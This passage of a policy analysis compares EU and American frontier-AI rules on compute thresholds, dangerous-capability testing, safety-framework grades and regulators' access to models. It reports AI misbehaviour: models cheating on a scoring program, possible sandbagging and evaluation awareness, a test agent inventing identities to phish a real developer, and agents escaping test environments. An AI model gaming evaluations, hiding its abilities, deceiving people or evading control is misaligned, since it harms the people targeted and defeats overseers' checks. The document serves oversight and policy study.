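A model with 49 billion active parameters would have to be trained on about 34 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold and 340 trillion to reach the one in the American state laws. Training on 34 trillion tokens is realistic, since two of the small models in the Commission's annex used 36 trillion each, but 340 trillion is more than nine times what those models used. A company could therefore build quite a capable model of this size without coming near the state threshold.

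The formula leaves out some of the computation used in later training. In reinforcement learning, for example, it covers the tokens on which the company adjusts the weights but not the computation used to generate attempts that the company throws away. The 400-billion-parameter model would need another 6.4 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice its original total, to reach the American threshold. Outsiders cannot rule out that much additional computation if the company publishes nothing about its later training.

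Synthetic data can determine whether even a small model crosses the EU line. Suppose the same large model writes 10 trillion tokens, and the company uses them to train a model with 50 billion active parameters. Training the small model takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. Writing the data takes about 8 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just over the line. If the company published the data, however, the EU would not count the operations used to write them, and the small model would fall well below the line even though its abilities were the same.

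The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent in estimates of training compute, so a provider could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was slightly over 10^25. This allowance is sensible for a forecast, but it makes the threshold less exact than it looks.

### Does compute identify the right models?

Legislators chose training compute because more of it has usually produced more capable models. A company can also estimate compute before the model exists, when nobody can yet test what the model does. Two models trained with the same compute may still differ in how dangerous they are.

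Models trained with more compute are not always more capable. Epoch judged in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. GPT-5 was nonetheless the more capable model in most respects. Epoch attributed the difference largely to OpenAI's greater use of reinforcement learning on a smaller base model.

Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 operations to train, which puts it above the threshold in the state laws. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch tracked three models above that threshold, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU would place all of these in its top tier. GPT-5 is not among the three. If it used less than 10^26 operations, California's definition would cover GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

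CSIS goes too far in inferring that California's law would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. The three models on Epoch's list of those trained with more than 10^26 operations all date from 2025. The list has no model released in 2026, not even Anthropic's Mythos. Epoch can count only models whose compute it can estimate, and companies that sell access to closed models seldom publish the models' size or the amount of training data. A model may be missing from the list because it used less than 10^26 operations, or because nobody outside the company knows how many it used.

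Outsiders cannot reliably check which of the newest closed models the state laws cover. California's transparency report does not have to include training compute, and the law does not require a company to explain why it considers a model exempt. The attorney general would probably have to open an investigation to find out. In the EU, a provider whose model crosses the compute threshold must give the Commission its compute estimate and describe its method, though the public does not see those details. American states could fix much of this at little expense by requiring large developers to confidentially report the training compute of each major model.

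Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, make a stronger criticism of the proxy in *Beyond FLOPs*. They argue that any compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Better data, distillation and new model designs can all produce similar abilities with fewer operations. They cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They also worry that companies will stop training just below a threshold and release worse models as a result.

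The examples support their main point, but less strongly than it may appear. The leading companies can also use a more efficient method, and with all their compute they can build a still more capable model. Compute can therefore remain a fair guide to which companies are at the frontier, even as it becomes a worse guide to what a particular model can do. The fear that companies will keep their training compute just below the threshold also seems overstated for the largest developers, because they compete mainly on how capable their models are, and the state duties are light compared with the cost of selling an inferior one.

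The right compute threshold depends on which models lawmakers want to cover. If they want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, they should lower the threshold over time, because efficiency gains let developers reach that level with less compute. If they want to cover only the leading models, they should raise it as companies train with more compute. The EU's definition suggests the second aim, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time. A provider could therefore argue in 2027 that its model trained with 10^25 operations no longer belongs in that group, even though a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no safer after a better model appears.

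President Biden's revoked order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The state laws have no equivalent and apply only to models designed for general use, so a specialised model for designing viruses would normally fall outside them however much compute its training used. The EU's rules for general-purpose models would probably not cover it either.

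### A fixed line or a decision by officials

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn do not want to replace compute with a broad judgment about danger, because they think a test with many qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. This is a good argument for starting with a number. A company planning a training run needs to know whether it will have to prepare a framework, and small companies need to be able to rule that out.

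The European Commission can designate a model that the compute threshold misses, but usually only after somebody has noticed the model. The provider's extra duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. If the company has already published the weights, people may have copied them by then, and the decision cannot recall those copies. Designation also adds work for an understaffed AI Office and gives officials discretion that a company may distrust. The Act limits that discretion slightly by letting a provider request a new assessment after six months if it has new reasons.

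Under an earlier version of California's SB 53, quoted by CSIS, the attorney general would have reported to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature would still have had to pass a new law before the state could regulate them. Under the final version of SB 53, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definition and can recommend a change but not make one. By contrast, the European Commission can adjust its threshold or add other indicators without a full amendment of the EU AI Act.

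Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The bill would require the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms and to include the models that present catastrophic risk. But greater efficiency is mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the Under Secretary could not do. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from covering models that the federal thresholds miss. Sponsors who want predictable rules could instead allow decreases with a long notice period and a written explanation.

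The EU's combination of a compute threshold and case-by-case designation seems better than either method alone. The threshold makes most cases easy to decide, providers can contest the result, and officials can add models below the threshold. However, adding a model works only if officials learn about it early enough, which is hardest when the developer is small and nobody is watching it.

### Rules for models or rules for companies

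A legislature could also regulate the developer as a whole. Much of the danger comes from how a developer protects its weights, uses models internally and responds to warnings, and these practices do not change each time it trains a new model. Regulating the developer also makes it harder to avoid a duty by splitting compute between models or by training the most capable one with a method that needs less compute.

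The state laws already base coverage partly on the developer rather than on the model alone. OpenAI would remain a frontier developer in California because it has trained GPT-4.5, even if its later models used less compute. But the main duties, which concern the company's framework, transparency reports and incident reports, apply to its frontier models. A large frontier developer could therefore release an important model to which few of these duties applied.

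Michigan's pending bill combines the two approaches. According to CSIS, it would cover a model that cost over $5 million in compute if the developer had also spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. The low threshold for each model would cover cheap but capable models, while the threshold for the company would exempt most start-ups and universities. CSIS thinks legislators may drop the $5 million threshold, as New York did. That threshold would cover many models that pose little danger, since a company with a large budget may spend $5 million on an ordinary model.

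Revenue and spending tests are best used to spare small companies. Regulators should not rely on them alone to judge whether a model is dangerous. A better American rule might use 10^26 operations to identify the companies that need a safety framework, then apply that framework to any of their general-purpose models that is at least as capable as the one that crossed the threshold. This would cover a case like GPT-5 even if its exact compute were unknown. It would still miss a dangerous model from a newcomer with a small budget, and both this rule and designation need a reliable way to measure what a model can do.

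## How dangerous capability is measured, and by whom

The frontier AI laws require developers to assess dangerous capabilities, but none requires a particular test. They mostly let developers choose the tests, run them and decide which results should cause concern. Some tests measure what a model can do alone, for example by asking it to break into a practice computer network. Others, called *human uplift studies*, compare how far people get on a task with and without the model's help.

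### Which risks developers must assess

Every state bill that CSIS examined covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. California's SB 53 added loss of control over the model, and New York and Illinois followed. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that a provider must always assess. One of them, harmful manipulation, appears in none of the state laws.

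| Risk | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing one | The model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to build |
| Cyberattack | The model attacks without meaningful human oversight | The model enables large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks by people |
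| Loss of control | The model evades the control of its developer or user | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model |
| Large-scale manipulation | Not listed | Always assessed |
| Fundamental rights | Not listed | Assessed if the provider finds a systemic risk |

The Code and SB 53 treat cyberattacks differently, and this affects which tests a developer needs. Suppose a criminal gang asks a model to find weaknesses in a hospital's computers, and the gang then plans and carries out the attack itself. The Code covers this because the model made the attack easier. SB 53 lists cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the gang's attack would probably fall outside its definition. A developer could satisfy California by testing how well its model hacks alone, but for the EU it must also test how much the model helps a human hacker.

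The Code's requirements are weaker for fundamental rights than for manipulation. A provider must consider threats to privacy, free expression and equal treatment when it lists possible risks, but it then decides which are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a provider could leave out discrimination against job applicants by arguing that much simpler software also discriminates against them.

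### Developers set the tests and the thresholds

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the bill's history on CalMatters' Digital Democracy legislation tracker. The legislature replaced this with a looser requirement that developers describe in a safety framework how they approach each subject. The California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" in its analysis.

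The EU Code demands more. Before releasing a model, a provider must:

- describe scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm;
- run evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests that look for unexpected abilities;
- estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be;
- compare the results with *risk tiers*, levels of danger that the provider has defined in its framework, and allow a margin for error.

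If the risk is too high, the provider must add safeguards and assess the model again. CSET notes that the provider must repeat this until every identified risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must also forecast when one of its models will reach the next tier.

Each provider writes its own tiers, and its estimate of a risk can be a single word such as "moderate". One company could set its first biological tier at helping a science graduate copy a known pathogen, and another at helping experts design a new one. The same model could then need extra safeguards only at the first company. Both companies would have to justify their choice, and the AI Office could reject a weak justification, but the Code does not specify which tier is right. METR, a testing non-profit, has published a template with sample tiers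 for developers to adapt, and notes that the Code does not require the template's wording.

Providers must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let officials see what the model did, but five samples can easily miss an occasional problem. If a model cheated in 5 percent of its attempts, five random samples would include no cheating about 77 percent of the time (0.95^5). With 60 samples, that falls to about 5 percent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should whenever a score matters to a release decision.

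### OpenAI's levels and Anthropic's

Developers use this freedom to set different scales. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The table gives the definitions from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework.

| Level | What it means for chemical and biological weapons |
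|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats |
| OpenAI: Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a known or new biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
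| Anthropic: CB-2 | The model significantly helps a capable team to make and use new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |

OpenAI's High and Critical levels are not equivalent to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2. For example, a model that could run a laboratory and produce a known pathogen without human help would be Critical at OpenAI but would not reach Anthropic's CB-2, because the pathogen is not new. The companies also compare their models with different alternatives. OpenAI measures how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021, so it still counts help that a person could get from any newer chatbot.

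OpenAI uses the same two level names, High and Critical, for cyberattack and for AI self-improvement. In September 2026 it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyberattack. That rating doesn't show whether the model would reach CB-1 or CB-2. A rating also doesn't always mean that the ability has been proven. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattack as a precaution.

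A model can be dangerous without crossing the next threshold on a given scale. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, its June 2026 safety report on the model, found that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company nonetheless judged that the model had not reached the next threshold, CB-2. A regulator who saw only that judgment would not learn that the model could help such attackers.

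To convert between the two companies' scales, someone would have to test the same models against both sets of criteria, using the same tasks and the same definition of significant help. Until then, a legislature that wrote "High" or "CB-2" into law would be adopting one company's judgment.

### How the method changes the result

Even when everyone agrees on what to measure, evaluators can get very different results from the same model. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes. It tries the model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve like this one:

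chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If β is low, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. With a β of 0.7, for example, doubling the odds of success at every length makes the horizon about 2.7 times as long.

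A capability estimate can depend on how the evaluator scores cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. An intermediate approach gave 71 hours. METR did not consider the results robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

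Counting cheating as failure is the better way to judge whether the model can do the work. But the cheating is also a concern, because a model that gets round a scoring program might get round other controls, and a single horizon figure doesn't show this. If a law applied special duties to models with a horizon above 40 hours, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how cheating was scored, so the law would have to specify that too.

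The software around a model, which evaluators call a *harness*, can matter just as much. It passes the task to the model, provides tools and manages what the model can remember. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests, evaluated GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing memory.

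The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same help. For a safety assessment, the higher score deserves more weight because attackers will also use the best set-up they can find. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous capabilities, but tests that do can be just as sensitive to the harness. The Code of Practice addresses this through *elicitation*, which means working to bring out a model's full abilities before measuring them. A provider must explain in its Model Report how it did this, so that readers can judge whether a low score could be due to poor elicitation rather than the model's limits.

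A low score could also mean that the model held back, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Under the Code, a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated is a possible source of risk. According to Uuk, the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are getting technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, outsiders may find it harder to tell an incapable model from one that is hiding its abilities.

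### Measuring the automation of AI research

The newest dispute is over how to measure the share of AI research that AI does itself. Lawmakers care because a company that uses its models to build the next ones could advance faster than evaluators can test its models, with fewer people checking the work. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, says Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how quickly this is happening (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*).

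Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they might share Claude's weaknesses. The company could test this by having researchers rate a random sample of the work without seeing the models' ratings.

Anthropic separately found no sustained doubling of its pace of development. This is compatible with the other finding, because a rapid rise in automation may bring only a modest gain in speed. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the company would finish in 74 percent of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace in this way. The calculation is crude, because AI may also do useful work that nobody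 would otherwise have done.

OpenAI used a third measure, the kind of task its system can do. On 6 September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. These claims don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has automated more of its research, because Anthropic reported a share of the work and OpenAI described what its system can do.

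The disclosure and audit duties in Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would cover AI that helps build new models with "little human involvement", as Lau and colleagues put it. The bill would have to define "little" with a number or a test. Otherwise, a company could assign an employee to approve each experiment and claim that people were still closely involved. The bill could instead require companies to report several figures, such as the share of new code that no person reviewed, the time between major training runs, and how often staff had to correct an AI system's research.

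Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have proposed a milder law, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would direct CAISI to track the trend and test directly whether frontier models can do AI research by themselves. CAISI could also ask developers to estimate how much work they complete without human review and to explain their calculations. MeriTalk notes that taking part in the tests would remain voluntary, so a company could decline if its figures were unfavorable.

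The EU already collects some of this information. Under the Code, a Model Report must describe how a company uses the model to develop other models and outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. But the Code does not prescribe a measure, so two reports could be as hard to compare as the American companies' announcements.

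### Grades for the safety frameworks

Developers set their own tests and thresholds, so it matters how precisely their frameworks commit them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, all from SaferAI, divided the criteria into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. A company scored 0 percent on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and 100 percent if it met the highest standard.

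| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median company scored 18 percent overall. A framework combining the companies' best answers on each criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. They did worst on risk analysis and evaluation, where even this combined framework would score only 39 percent. No company scored above 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many wrote only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Several measured their risk against competitors' models, which could allow all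 companies to lower their standards together if every company did it.

The grades assess companies' written frameworks, not how carefully the companies act, so a company that ignored a detailed framework would still score well. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each company had set thresholds, but not whether it had set them at the right level. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company that came third, write its framework. Anthropic's grade is out of date because the company replaced the graded policy in February 2026.

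Other reviewers reached different rankings. AI Lab Watch, which also considered what companies did outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained firmer commitments. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Although the reviewers disagreed about the order, they all found the general standard low.

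Stelling and colleagues describe how xAI dropped specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft of its framework. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattack, and in August it published a final version without those thresholds. The timing does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but a law that let the company choose its own thresholds would not have prevented their removal.

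### Common tests or developers' discretion

Supporters of common standards want to end developers' freedom to set their own. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". It suggests sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with a fixed set of safeguards for each tier. A developer could then not lower its standards when a competitor released a stronger model, and the public could see how much danger the law allowed.

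The FRONTIER Act, a proposed bill, sets one general standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, praises the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". Opponents of writing a test into law worry that it would soon be out of date. Under the bill, licensed organisations would compete to verify that developers meet the standard, and the government could revoke the licence of any organisation whose work proved unreliable. OpenAI has endorsed outside reviews of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

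Competition among verifiers could improve the tests, but it could also favour lenient verifiers if developers choose and pay them. The threat of losing a licence helps only if the government can recognise bad work before a catastrophe. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier might go years without an obvious failure. Fathom itself wants the government to have the power to make companies close gaps earlier.

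Another weakness of common tests is that companies can prepare for them. If the questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high or low score then means little. A public authority can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, but this requires skilled staff and, for tests about biological weapons, possibly classified information.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recognized that its methods could quickly become outdated. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they asked for regular reviews, emergency updates in exceptional cases, and a unit in the AI Office to follow developments in frontier AI. They complained that nobody in the office was responsible for doing this.

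The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a law can standardize how developers report a test without prescribing the test itself. It could require them to state which version of the model they tested, which harness and tools they used, how many attempts they allowed, and how they scored cheating. These rules would go out of date slowly, and they would have made the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra much easier to interpret. CAISI and the AI Office could add a small set of secret tests for weapons and cyberattack, the risks most clearly covered by both American and European rules, and replace the tests as models improve.

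Thresholds are harder to agree on because they depend on values as well as science. Better tests cannot determine how much easier a model may make it to build a biological weapon, because that depends on how much risk is acceptable. Legislators could set a minimum threshold for each of the gravest risks and let developers adopt stricter ones. This would still leave room for judgment, but a company could no longer delete a threshold after its model crossed it.

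## Who may examine the models and the records

CAISI and the AI Office can run secret tests only on models they can access, and they can check a company's own tests only if they see its records. Outsiders may have four kinds of access, and each lets them find different faults. Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives no significant help to someone making a pathogen.

- From *published summaries*, a reader learns what the company claims and can hold it to that later. The reader cannot tell whether the testers asked 20 questions or 2,000, or whether the company left out a bad result.
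- With *full documents*, such as complete test records and internal risk assessments, an examiner might find that the testers had left the model's refusal filter on. The low score would then reflect the filter, not what the model knows. But no record can show the result of a test that nobody ran.
- By *using the model*, an examiner can repeat the test without the filter and try new questions, ideally before release. This reveals little about how the company protects its weights or handles warnings, and a model that recognises the test may hold back.
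- With access to *internals and staff*, an examiner can study the weights and source code and question the people who trained the model. One of them may have warned managers about the filter. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's abilities from its weights, however.

One kind of access often cannot replace another. Examiners might quickly learn from a company's access logs that too many employees can copy a model's weights, but they would not learn this from using the model, even for a year.

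The amount of access testers get also matters. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes cyber tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in late July. AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and sent phishing emails to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. If every run carried the same risk, a tester limited to five runs would have had about a 65 percent chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

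### Who gets what

The table shows the routine access each arrangement gives. State attorneys general can also seek records when they investigate a company.

| Arrangement | Published summaries | Full documents | Use of the model | Internals or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Public | State receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | No | Whistleblowers only |
| New York | Public | As in California | No | No |
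| Illinois | Public | State receives incident reports; an auditor checks compliance from 2028 | No right for the state | Whistleblowers only |
| EU | Public summary of training content | AI Office, on request; also Model Reports from Code signatories | AI Office, on request; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Source code, on request |
| CAISI agreements | No legal duty | What the developer agrees to share | CAISI, before release | What the developer agrees to share |
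| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Public, including a redacted audit report | Yearly auditor; for very large developers, a licensed verifier at any time | Not listed in the sponsors' summary | Not listed in the sponsors' summary |

None of the three states can require a developer to let officials test a model. An official in New York can read that a company ran a biological test but has no routine way to repeat it. Whistleblowers partly make up for this, because an employee may know what the published report left out. New York's legislature removed whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. The removal is odd, since such protection costs companies little and needs no expert staff in the state government.

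### How the EU gets access

Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the Commission move from questions to tests in five steps.

1. The AI Office may begin a *structured dialogue* with the provider before it sends any formal request.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that the Act makes a provider keep, or any other information it needs to assess compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* notes that the Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons.
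3. The provider must answer. The request has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.
4. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.
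5. For that evaluation, the Commission may request access through an API, the interface through which other software uses a model, or through other technical means, including source code. It may appoint independent experts to do the work, as the European Commission's *Article 92* explains.

Under the second ground for an evaluation, the AI Office could test a model that seemed dangerous even if its provider had answered every question well and was not suspected of a breach.

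Article 92 does not mention model weights, but access to them probably falls under "other technical means". Draft procedural rules covered weights, hosting infrastructure and source code, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The European Commission has since adopted an implementing regulation on evaluations and fines. Inspecting weights on the company's own computers would be much safer than sending the Commission a copy, because each additional copy could be stolen.

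Neither article gives the Commission an express right to interview a model's developers. However, according to Mondaq, the AI Office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own models, and it can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates those systems. If ChatGPT counts as such a system, the office could question OpenAI's staff about the product, though it might have to justify questions that were really about the model.

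Sources disagree about the maximum fine for withholding information or access. Lawfare gives 1 percent of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq gives 3 percent or €15 million, the same as for other breaches by model providers. Mondaq's figure seems right, because the lower one comes from Article 99, which concerns misleading answers about AI systems. For a company with €20 billion in yearly sales, the maximum would be €200 million at 1 percent and €600 million at 3 percent.

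### The first requests

Before these powers took effect, the AI Office relied on providers to cooperate voluntarily. In March, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the European Parliament that from August providers would have to answer questions and, where necessary, give access to their models (Agence Europe).

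The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, in two sets, on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Wright and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives this date, but Mondaq gives 29 August.

The safety requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered how the companies protect their models, use independent evaluators, and monitor models already on the market. The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55.

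Virkkunen did not name the recipients when she announced the requests in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already held close talks with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Skipping those providers is a sensible use of a small staff, but it means outsiders cannot conclude that a company is under suspicion because it received a request, or that it complies because it did not.

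Providers of general-purpose models have a duty to answer requests for information under Article 91, although the title "Simple request for information" may have made the requests look optional. According to Mondaq, a provider of an AI system need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. This exemption from answering does not seem to apply to general-purpose models.

The companies replied. In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office was still analysing their answers (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She did not describe the answers, so the public knows what the Commission asked about but not whether any company's outside testing was good enough.

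Virkkunen also said in Lisbon that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts, but Article 55 requires only an evaluation, which CSIS notes can be internal or external. The Code of Practice contains a firmer commitment to outside evaluators, but Meta has not signed it and could argue that its own staff had evaluated a model adequately.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about their safety incidents. On 4 December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* is premature in calling the inquiries an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes the spokesperson and reports, from unnamed sources, that formal proceedings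 could begin in December or January.

The Commission does not seem to have used Article 92 against either company yet. For past incidents, documents may be more useful than a new test. Repeating the July cyber evaluation could show that OpenAI's agents still tend to break out, but only records from the time could show what the company knew about that risk beforehand.

Models under development remain the hardest to examine. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market. On that view, the Commission could examine an unreleased model only after something had gone wrong. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader reading, in which the escapes could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. A court may have to choose between the two readings, because access is most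 useful while a company can still change the model.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

CAISI has almost the opposite position. It can see some models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

After Anthropic showed in April that Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, the Trump administration briefly considered government review of the most capable models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order to ensure that models with significant security implications are released "after they've been proven safe". The order President Trump signed in June instead made early government access voluntary and gives officials no power to withhold approval.

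While the administration was working on the order, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS says the tests cover what the models can do and what this means for national security. This testing may be more useful than anything the state laws provide, because CAISI can consult officials who know how real attackers work, and companies may show CAISI dangerous results that they would never publish.

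The arrangement also has weaknesses. Meta is not among the five developers that have agreed to tests. Any of the five could withdraw, or hand over a model three days before launch, leaving CAISI little time to look for anything unusual. No statute requires a company to delay a release if the results are bad. Developers may still cooperate to avoid harsher treatment. The June export controls on two Anthropic models gave companies a reason to keep officials informed even if no law requires it.

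On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the company decides how much access the auditor gets. The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and a company can breach it without penalty. It is therefore weaker than the Illinois law, even though it reaches more of the country.

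Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company on 12 September to having outside evaluators embedded in it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. These were statements of intent, and their value depends on the terms the evaluators get. An evaluator who works inside a company can attend safety meetings and notice when staff disagree with the official assessment, which nobody can do through an API. But the company could restrict what evaluators read or require its approval before they publish anything. American bank supervisors have long placed examiners inside the largest banks, with legal powers that a company cannot cancel. Without similar powers, embedded AI evaluators would depend on the company's permission.

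### What the audit laws require

People use "audit" to mean two things. A *compliance audit* checks whether a company did what it promised in its framework. An *adequacy assessment* checks whether those measures make the model safe enough. A company that promises too little can pass the first and fail the second.

| Law or proposal | What an outsider must check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Nothing, though developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | No requirement |
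| Illinois | Compliance with the framework and related duties | Yearly, from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | The model's systemic risks, with two exceptions | As part of the model's evaluation |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Compliance, and whether the safeguards are adequate | Twice a year, and whenever CAISI's director asks |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Compliance for large developers; adequacy as well for very large ones | Compliance yearly; adequacy continuously |

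Bills have often lost their compulsory outside checks during negotiations, as SB 53 did. New York's legislators removed them from the RAISE Act after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. Massachusetts's pending bill would also require only disclosure. Michigan's would make outside checks compulsory, but it is far from becoming law.

Illinois is an exception to this pattern. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) calls the Illinois law the closest parallel to the audits in the June federal draft. But an Illinois auditor checks only compliance, while the federal draft also called for an adequacy assessment.

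The EU Code is more demanding because it calls for an evaluation of the model, but its exceptions are generous. The exception for providers that cannot find suitable experts will probably apply most often to new dangers, because few people yet know how to test for them. The AI Office could limit the use of this exception by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and asking a provider which of them it had approached.

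### A licence for auditors

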